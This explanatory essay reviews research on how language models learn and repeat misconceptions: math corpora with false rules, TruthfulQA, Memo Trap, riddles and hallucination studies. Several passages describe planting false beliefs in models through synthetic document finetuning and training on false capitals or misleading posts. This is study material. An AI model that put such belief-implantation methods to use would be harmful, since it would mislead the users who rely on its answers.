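On the stricter measure, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors, a preference of about 1.4 to 1. Against the single error that appeared in the training text, the correct answer received 77.6%, and pair accuracy was 87.4%. The pairwise tests exaggerated the margin above 50% by a factor of three to four.

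| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Consistent rule, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that can't compute the correct answer scores below 50%, because it spreads probability over answers that happen to be on the list of errors. The low figures for small models on the main corpus therefore don't show that these models favor false answers. Krestnikov estimated this effect by training models on a related set of problems with no false answers, where the correct share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million.

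With a consistent false rule, the correct answer's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length. The false rule tends to give slightly shorter answers, and shorter answers tend to be more probable because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. When the right and wrong answers were equally long, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3% on the main corpus, and to nearly 50% on the second. The models showed little preference between the true and false systems.

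One consistent false rule was an exception and did worse than the truth. In a separate set of experiments, models of every size gave the correct answer more than half the probability against this rule, though the correct answer's share fell from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest.

The preference for correct answers over random errors is harder to find on problems that were not in the training text. In a further experiment with 500,000 training texts and about 2,500 new test problems, GPT-2-style models with up to 202 million parameters scored below 50% when the answers were equally long. Two models based on Qwen3, a more recent family from Alibaba, scored 56.8% with 418 million parameters and 54.9% with 474 million. A GPT-2-style model of similar size averaged 51.2% over two training runs (52.3% and 50.1%), so architecture may matter as much as size.

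### The failed test of description length

If models favor the truth because it has a shorter description, they should favor it more as the false answers take more bits to describe. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and neither test supported it.

In one experiment, each type of problem had several short false rules, and the training text used one of them at random for each wrong solution. Nothing in the problem indicated which rule would apply. Specifying the choice takes 1 extra bit per wrong solution with two rules and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, with ten. Over 5,000 wrong solutions, ten rules add more than 16,000 bits, so the false system has a much longer description than the true one.

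Increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised pair accuracy from 79.1% to 90.1%, as predicted, but only because it divided the false answers' probability among more strings. The correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. This fall is weak evidence that extra rules favoured the false answers, because the model had only 3.5 million parameters and models of that size score too low on this measure anyway. The earlier text interpreted the rise in pair accuracy as a real preference that grew with the complexity of the falsehood, but the latest version withdraws this interpretation.

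The other experiment raised the description length of the false answers in four steps and used models of several sizes. The results for the largest model, with 86 million parameters, show the same divergence:

| Description length of the false side | Correct share against the error in the text | Correct share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (a single rule) | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Level 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
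| Level 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| Level 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

Krestnikov also measured compression directly, by running the correct and incorrect answers through gzip, an ordinary file compressor, but the results were no more conclusive. Pair accuracy tended to be higher where the incorrect answers compressed less well, with a correlation of 0.67 across nine conditions. But several of those conditions had inflated pair accuracies, because adding rules divides the probability among more errors as well as making the text more varied. When the calculation used the total share for the five conditions with different numbers of rules, the correlation became negative, although with so few points this could be due to chance.

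The prediction may have been wrong because choosing unpredictably among ten false rules makes false solutions harder to encode but no less frequent. A predictor can spread half its probability over ten answers as easily as it can assign half to one. The extra bits raise the loss on the false solutions but don't make the correct solutions more probable.

This weakens the version of the compression argument in which a model assigns a falsehood less probability overall because it takes longer to describe. It doesn't affect the claim that models lack the capacity to store scattered errors, since a model can assign probability to some error occurring without having stored any particular one.

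### False answers that a model can learn to predict

If the number of bits doesn't matter, perhaps it matters whether the model can predict the next error. Krestnikov tested this with multiplication problems and a fixed table of ten numbers. In each wrong solution, a digit of the problem determined which number from the table to add to the correct product. For example, if the digit was 7 and the table gave 6 for 7, the training text would say 12 × 7 = 90 instead of 84.

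This rule for choosing the error is called the selector. Models could partly learn it when it depended on one digit, but they learned much less when it depended on two or three. The table contained the same ten numbers in every case, so the experiment varied how predictable the errors were without changing the numbers that produced them.

The correct answer's share was about 55% with random errors and about 43% with the one-digit selector. This held for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the largest in the study. With two- and three-digit selectors, the share was about 50%.

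The correct answer was still more probable than the particular false answer that the selector picked. Between those two, it had 64% to 72% of the probability, depending on model size. As a rough illustration, if the correct answer has 43% of the total probability and 65% of the two-way probability, the selected false answer has about 23% and the other false answers share the remaining 34%. The model assigned more than half of the total probability to false answers, but divided it among them.

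A share below 50% may also mean that models trained with the one-digit selector were worse at multiplication. The two kinds of training text used the same generator but contained different problems, so the experiment doesn't rule this out. Krestnikov reports the result as a shift in probability and doesn't claim that the models came to prefer the falsehood.

A popular misconception is even easier to predict than these errors because it needs no selector. People who give a false percentage for how much of the brain we use nearly always say 10%. The experiments with a consistent false rule are therefore a closer comparison, especially those in which false solutions outnumber correct ones.

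### When false answers outnumber true ones

To test the effect of more frequent falsehoods, Krestnikov trained the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, on correct solutions mixed in different proportions with solutions from one consistent false rule. Each problem in this experiment has only one false answer, so pair accuracy is not inflated.

| Correct to false solutions in the training text | Pairs in which the false answer was more probable |
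|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52.8% |
| 40/60 | 72.2% |
| 30/70 | 85.3% |
| 20/80 | 90.4% |

This result is the closest to the repetition objection. Once the false system was more common, the model usually favored it, and the truth had no visible advantage to offset its lower frequency. The 20/80 mixture has the same proportions as the earlier example, in which 200 writers answer a question correctly and 800 answer it falsely.

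Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, not the probability itself. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would give the false answer 60% probability at a 40/60 mixture, so it would rank that answer higher in every pair. A figure of 72% means that the model's estimates varied from problem to problem, as expected for a model this small. Larger models might follow the majority more reliably, but the published frequency results with a consistent rule cover only the smallest model.

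Random errors gave a different result. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora in which each problem had one correct solution and either one, two or four different wrong ones.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share if the model matched frequencies | Measured correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

When errors were scattered, the models gave the truth more probability than its frequency warranted, and the excess did not shrink as errors became more common. Although the earlier text said that pressure toward compression outweighs frequency until false solutions are more than four times as common, on this stricter measure most of the probability was on the false side when they were only twice as common. The 56.3% in the first row is below the earlier 59.0% because this test covered a wider set of problems.

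### From a false rule to a popular claim

Unlike a false rule, the 10% claim supplies only one wrong answer. The two kinds of error saved almost the same number of bits in the storage calculation, which is a reason to expect similar behavior from trained models. The mathematical experiments don't test this, because none of them repeats a single false statement and measures how many repetitions it takes to outweigh the truth.

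An experiment with Wikipedia comes somewhat closer, because it concerns names and dates instead of calculations. Krestnikov replaced entities in Wikipedia paragraphs, at random or consistently, and trained models on a mixture of original and altered text. With consistent replacements, the models preferred the original paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. The random replacements gave no usable result, because thousands of false names were possible and even a model trained only on the original text gave the correct name less than 6% of the total probability.

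The mathematical corpora also don't meet the compression argument's first premise, that a great many true statements reflect the same world. In most of these experiments, correct solutions help predict only other correct solutions, just as solutions that follow a false rule help predict only other false ones. A defender of the compression argument could fairly say that the experiments leave out the main advantage true statements have.

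Some of the experiments partly restored the preference for correct answers. When Krestnikov added calculations from other areas of mathematics that could verify an answer, models preferred the correct answer over a consistent false one in 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million. Without these checks, the figures were 47.2% and 51.4%. Mixing in correct problems from other areas also raised the smallest model's pair accuracy on differentiation from 35% to 56% when they made up a quarter of the text, but the improvement was smaller when they made up half. Both results suggest that connected facts can shift models toward the truth, but neither experiment used the stricter measure.

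An earlier version of the preprint describes a less successful attempt. The false rule for multiplication always gave too small a product, so the text might predict 40 objects and then report a count of 50. In some versions, the text gave a different excuse for each discrepancy, which should have made the false theory take more information to describe. When then tested on ordinary problems without counts, the smallest model still preferred the correct answer in only 48–50% of pairs. It had learned to continue texts containing excuses, but this didn't affect its answers elsewhere.

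*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses isolated facts, which are more like popular misconceptions. It continued training a language model on biographies of 2,000 people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or company, and the other half had no conflict. Important names were random invented words, so the model could not have learned the answers earlier. A comparison model was trained on the same text without one biography from each conflicting pair.

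This design isolates the effect of a contradiction, but each pair contains one biography of each kind, so neither version is more popular. Liu and colleagues found a link between frequency and recall, but they didn't count documents that gave a different answer. A direct test of the repetition objection would combine the two approaches. It might use 800 documents that give one version of a fact and 200 that give another, then vary the wording and the number of related facts that support each version.

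### How many documents it takes to implant a false fact

Researchers who want a model to accept a particular falsehood, usually to test safety methods, have measured how many documents this takes. In synthetic document finetuning, the technique they use, a language model writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the falsehood as true. The researchers then finetune an already trained model on these documents.

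*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 such documents. The models typically began to answer in line with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (about 1 million to 5 million tokens). At 10,000, they did so consistently for plausible falsehoods, both in open-ended questions and in multiple-choice questions that offered the true and false versions. More documents continued to strengthen the effect for falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts, and on a harder test in which the model read a true and a false account and had to decide which was more likely.

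Slocum and colleagues also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the total amount of training fixed, so the model saw each document more often. This made little difference for plausible falsehoods, but it made training less effective for falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts. Repetition alone may therefore be enough for a misconception that sounds reasonable, such as the 10% claim, while a more surprising one needs varied text that presents it in many contexts.

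These numbers don't transfer directly to pretraining, because the documents are concentrated in a short period of extra training and none of them says that the fact is false. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing in unrelated text or using fewer documents also affects how far a model accepts the implanted fact. In pretraining, documents that repeat a misconception make up a tiny share of the text, and refutations may outnumber them, as they do among Dolma's documents on vaccines and autism.

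Another set of figures seems to show that far fewer documents are needed. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 40 false facts with between 1 and 500 documents each. They report a "belief rate" that rises with the number of documents:

| Documents per training fact | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
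| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

The text gives 0.08 as the rate for one document, but the results table lists it as the rate for the original model.

The belief rate measures how the model responds to 80 false facts it never saw in training, not whether it learned the 40 it was trained on. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any false fact placed in its prompt, so in training, each document followed a prompt that stated its fact. They then tested the model by stating each of the 80 new facts in the prompt. The rate is the share of responses that went along with the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. If responses that did mention the prompt also count, the rate was already 0.30 for the original model and rose to 0.57 with 500 documents per fact.

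The table therefore shows how well training on some false facts prepares a model to accept others. The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. With 100 documents per fact, the share of simple questions answered in line with an unfamiliar false fact rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. For comparison, to get a model to hold one specific false fact without a reminder in the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger trained it on 10,000 documents about that fact alone.

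## When a stored misconception becomes the model's answer

Training on enough documents can make a model repeat a false fact. In ordinary use, though, the stored claim competes with other information, such as an instruction in the prompt or the correct fact, if the model has stored that too. This competition is easiest to study with fixed phrases, because models have clearly memorized them and the right answer is undisputed.

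### Famous sayings with a different ending

Memo Trap is a set of 936 short tasks in which an instruction conflicts with a familiar saying. In one task, the model has to write a quote that ends in "heavy", starting from "Absence makes the heart grow". It passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so guessing would score 50%.

Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu entered Memo Trap in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) found in *Inverse Scaling* that, in most model families, larger models chose the familiar ending more often. GPT-4 scored below 50% and lower than every GPT-3 model. One weakness of the task is that a model could start with the familiar word and still reach the required ending, as in "fonder and the suitcase heavy".

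McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Suppose that without the instruction, a model assigns "fonder" 1,000 times the probability of "heavy". The instruction then has to shift the odds by more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to make "heavy" more probable. If a larger model has memorized the saying so strongly that the ratio is 100,000, the instruction has to shift the odds by about 17 bits. But larger models may also respond more strongly to instructions, so accuracy could either fall or rise with size.

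It did both when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models:

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| One solved example added | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Solved example with its reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |

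With only the instruction, accuracy fell and then partly recovered as model size increased, but the largest model still did worse than chance. Wei, Kim and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models can recite the saying but not ignore it. A single example greatly helped the three larger models, so the memorized ending was easy to override once the task was clear. In the last row, models had to write out their reasoning and answer, which the smallest model could rarely do.

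Accuracy can also fall during a single training run. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell as the models processed more text, and it fell faster in the larger models. We would expect this if exposure strengthens memorized phrases. However, the researchers chose tasks already known to show inverse scaling, so the result doesn't indicate how common such declines are.

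All these models date from 2023 or earlier. The closest evidence for models from early 2026 comes from riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

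Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model gave an inventive answer where a literal one was enough. In contrast, 100 adults answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly.

To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Extended reasoning might have helped, as it did on Memo Trap, but none of the models used it. Performance also varied widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer when it should have.

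### What TruthfulQA measured

TruthfulQA tests misconceptions directly, whereas a model that recites a saying or a riddle has not necessarily made a false claim. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, on 38 subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested the early questions on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and kept the 437 that it didn't consistently answer correctly. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

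An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. The best score among the models tested was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 model with a prompt that encouraged helpful and truthful answers. A human participant scored 94%. The researchers had filtered out questions that GPT-3 tended to answer correctly, so GPT-3's score doesn't estimate how often it repeated misconceptions in general.

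Larger models in the same family were usually less truthful, as the researchers had predicted for imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Small models may score well simply because they say so little, but this can't explain the whole trend. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which every model ranked the same answers. Two other checks suggest that the questions tested misconceptions and not just odd phrasing:

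- When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.
- When they paraphrased the questions, the scores hardly changed. The false answers therefore didn't depend on one form of words, as they would if the models had stored only a fixed question and its reply.

The GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar decline with size, although the researchers had not used them to filter the questions. Michaelov and Bergen found that the Pythia models' scores on both multiple-choice versions fell during training and were lower in larger models. Pythia models are not later trained as assistants, so their scores are better evidence about the effect of predicting web text than the scores of finished chatbots.

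### Why later TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret

Lin and colleagues also collected results for several models released soon after the first version of the test, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained using human feedback. These models did better but still scored well below the human participant. Wei, Kim and colleagues point to results in which TruthfulQA scores fell as model size increased and then rose. We therefore can't assume that the original decline applies to today's models.

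A recent model's high score on TruthfulQA is also weak evidence that it did not store the misconceptions. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so they may be in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. In the *Hubble* experiments, even one copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on some tests. Contamination can teach a model the expected answer to a TruthfulQA question without affecting how it handles other misconceptions.

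Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also makes it harder to tell from a model's answers what it has stored. A model rewarded for truthful answers may learn to give the correction while still storing the misconception. Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test, since training on TruthfulQA answers helped Joshi and colleagues' model much less on a separate set of misconceptions than on TruthfulQA.

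A better test of the repetition objection would compare the same model before and after post-training, using new questions about misconceptions that were common in its training data. If false answers were frequent before post-training and rare afterwards, this would suggest pretraining had stored them and post-training had changed which answer the model gave.

### Errors on facts that the model knows

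Recent models still give answers that conflict with facts they can state correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either of the two, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, saying that a physicist did not formulate special relativity rules out Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi.

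The researchers also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether they knew it. The table gives the results for each model at its higher reasoning setting, without web access.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when it knew both facts | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
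| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |

Missing knowledge still mattered, since the models were wrong 27–37% of the time when they failed at least one of the separate questions. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate at these settings fell to zero. With less reasoning, error rates rose sharply for Claude (to 23.9%) and DeepSeek (to 37.2%), but Gemini did slightly better.

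Hu and colleagues found similar errors when they tested models on 500 everyday choices, with error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one example, someone wants to visit a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash.

Their explanation is that a frequent association in the training data can outweigh the condition in the prompt. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly proportional to how much more often its association appears in training. But they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two associations. In the Memo Trap calculation, that would mean the instruction supplied 0 bits, so the model would have to give the more frequent answer. Most of the answers were correct, so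 real prompts clearly have some effect.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as a link between a person and an award, and not from a general preference for famous names. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of questions, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and links, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. The researchers did not count how often these associations occur in training data, so the evidence linking the errors to frequency is indirect.

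### From a false capital to a wrong decision

These tests start with associations that models learned in ordinary training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) instead planted false facts and measured how much these affected decisions. They continued training eight existing models on simple statements about capital cities. For each target country, they added 1,000 statements with a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Comparison models received the same number of extra true statements in the same positions.

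The direct test compares the probabilities of the true and false capitals after a prompt such as "The capital of France is". After training on false capitals, the models assigned a higher probability to the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases.

The researchers then used the same models in a game called Guess the Capital:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital, the false capital and six others.
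2. The model answers seven true-or-false questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four named cities. It doesn't see the whole board, and its training contained no examples of the game.
3. A fixed rule chooses the city that best fits the seven answers.

The true and false capitals have different answers to exactly four of the questions. The rule can correct any single wrong answer, so the false capital can beat the true one only if at least three of these four answers favor the false one, or if two do and the tie-break also favors it.

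| Model | False capital favored in direct test | False capital chosen in game: true training | False capital chosen in game: false training | Correct choices in game: true training | Correct choices in game: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
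| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

False training raised the share of games in which the rule chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model could therefore complete the sentence with "Berlin" almost every time but rarely give answers that led to Berlin in the game.

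The direct test exaggerates how completely the falsehood replaced the truth. In the training text for the two smallest Qwen models, each target country still had 465 true statements, and the false ones outnumbered them by about two to one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the false capital about 68% of the probability, but it would score 100% because it would always rank that capital first. With only 500 false statements to 465 true ones, both models still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

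Error correction in the game explains only part of the gap. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model's answers favored the false capital about 45% of the time after false training and 31% after true training. If its answers were independent, at least three of the four would favor the false capital in about 25% and 9% of games. These rough estimates are slightly above the measured 21.3% and 6.9%. Most of the gap therefore appears when the model moves from completing a familiar sentence to answering a question about a group of cities.

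False training could affect a fact even when the model still passed the direct test on it. With 500 false statements, the smallest Qwen model's preference for the true capital in the cases it passed fell from about 26.5 bits per token to 0.2. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true capital to the false one. Between two models trained only on true statements, the same cases produced 3 such changes on average.

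False training also caused errors with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the fixed rule can choose a third city.

### Teaching the models the true capitals again

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on the true capitals after they had learned the false ones. In one experiment with Qwen models, the false statements had originally replaced the true ones. After correction, the models favored the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they made the correct choice in the game only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models without the earlier false training reached 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

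The models answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, so they had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions. That loss seems to explain the result better than a misconception that survived correction, because the models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

A popular misconception usually appears alongside the truth in training data, so the more relevant experiment is one in which researchers added false statements without removing the true ones. Accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it, and models that had earlier been trained on false statements did not consistently do worse than those that had not. Truthful training may therefore do much less harm when the model has seen both versions all along.

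### The story without its number

Capital cities are simple facts with no story attached. For a more realistic case, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

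The researchers trained a Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters according to their appendix, on 100 passages based on the posts. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other models on corrected versions of the passages or on neutral text. They repeated each kind of training three times and gave every model 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing.

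| Training text | Answers that asserted arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, but after training on the misleading posts, the model made 13 of its 15 false assertions in response to them. The claim was most common in public briefings, where it appeared in 7 of 9 answers. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others reported 13, 18 or 133, so searching for 183 would miss more than half of the false answers.

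In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number and the legal wording separately. Models given passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" produced claims of such arrests in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Models given passages that mentioned charges instead never produced claims of arrests, even when the number was wrong. With only 12 answers in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs.

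People who copied the Facebook message about the calendar did the reverse, keeping the false figure of 823 years while changing other details. They could paste the number, but the bushfire models had to recall it. An arbitrary number also takes more bits to store than the idea that police arrested arsonists, which fits many sentences about the fires. This may be why the models retained the idea better than the number, although the experiment didn't measure storage.

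As training continued, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but the answers didn't become more accurate. Most of those early replies changed to 133, which is still far above the true number of people charged. When the researchers applied a fixed rule based on whether the reported number exceeded 50 or 100, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 of 96. But models with only neutral training also ended with 68 wrong outcomes, so a weak model's bad guesses caused much of this error.

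Correct information in the prompt easily suppressed the false claim. When given four prompts that explained the difference between arrests, charges and other legal action, none of the models trained on the misleading posts answered that people had been arrested for arson.

### An isolated sentence or a wider change

A model might store a misconception as a sentence with few connections to anything else. It would then answer "10%" when asked the familiar question of how much of their brains people use, but still correctly predict the effects of a small stroke. Alternatively, learning the claim might change the model's answers to related questions, so that it also underestimates the harm from strokes. The second case is more serious, because a user could receive false advice without seeing the misconception.

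The capital game mostly supports the first possibility. Even 1,000 false statements changed relatively few decisions, and the largest increases, in the smallest Qwen model and Gemma, were far below the direct scores. Broad damage also seems limited. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with false training on capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points below one with matched true training. The bushfire claim spread further, appearing in answers to prompts that didn't mention arson, but those answers were all about the same fires. This shows that a model can repeat a claim when the wording and context change, but it doesn't show that the claim affected the model's answers about other subjects.

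Researchers can test neighboring claims more directly with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the model treats a statement as true. In informal experiments with two Llama 3 models, training on tens of thousands of invented documents about one false claim raised the probe's estimate for that claim. In the 3-billion-parameter model, estimates for related statements also rose for all three claims tested, but in the 8-billion-parameter model they rose clearly for only one, the claim that the results of mathematical calculations depend on where you are.

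In one example, documents recommending bad baking methods, such as adding frozen butter to cake batter, raised the probe's estimate for the main claim by 0.38 in the larger model but lowered its average estimate for related claims by 0.02. Estimates for unrelated statements changed more in the smaller model. Both models also became somewhat worse at separating ordinary true statements from false ones, but training the larger model on mathematical examples with no implanted falsehood had a similar effect. Each group of related claims had only 20 statements, and a change in the probe's estimate doesn't necessarily change what the model writes.

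Training also pushes a model to keep a misconception separate from related knowledge, since applying the 10% claim to strokes would make its predictions of medical text worse. The Llama results and the drop from 14.4 to 3.1 points across the three Qwen2.5 models suggest that larger models may be better at keeping the two apart. But size alone doesn't ensure this, since Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, showed an increase of 10.3 points.

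These experiments may overstate how much a popular misconception affects related answers, because the false text was highly concentrated. In the capital experiments with the two smallest Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens. In ordinary pretraining, a misconception accounts for a tiny share of the text and often appears with corrections. But it may also recur throughout training and in many more contexts than a list of capitals, which could give it connections that a short experiment would not produce.
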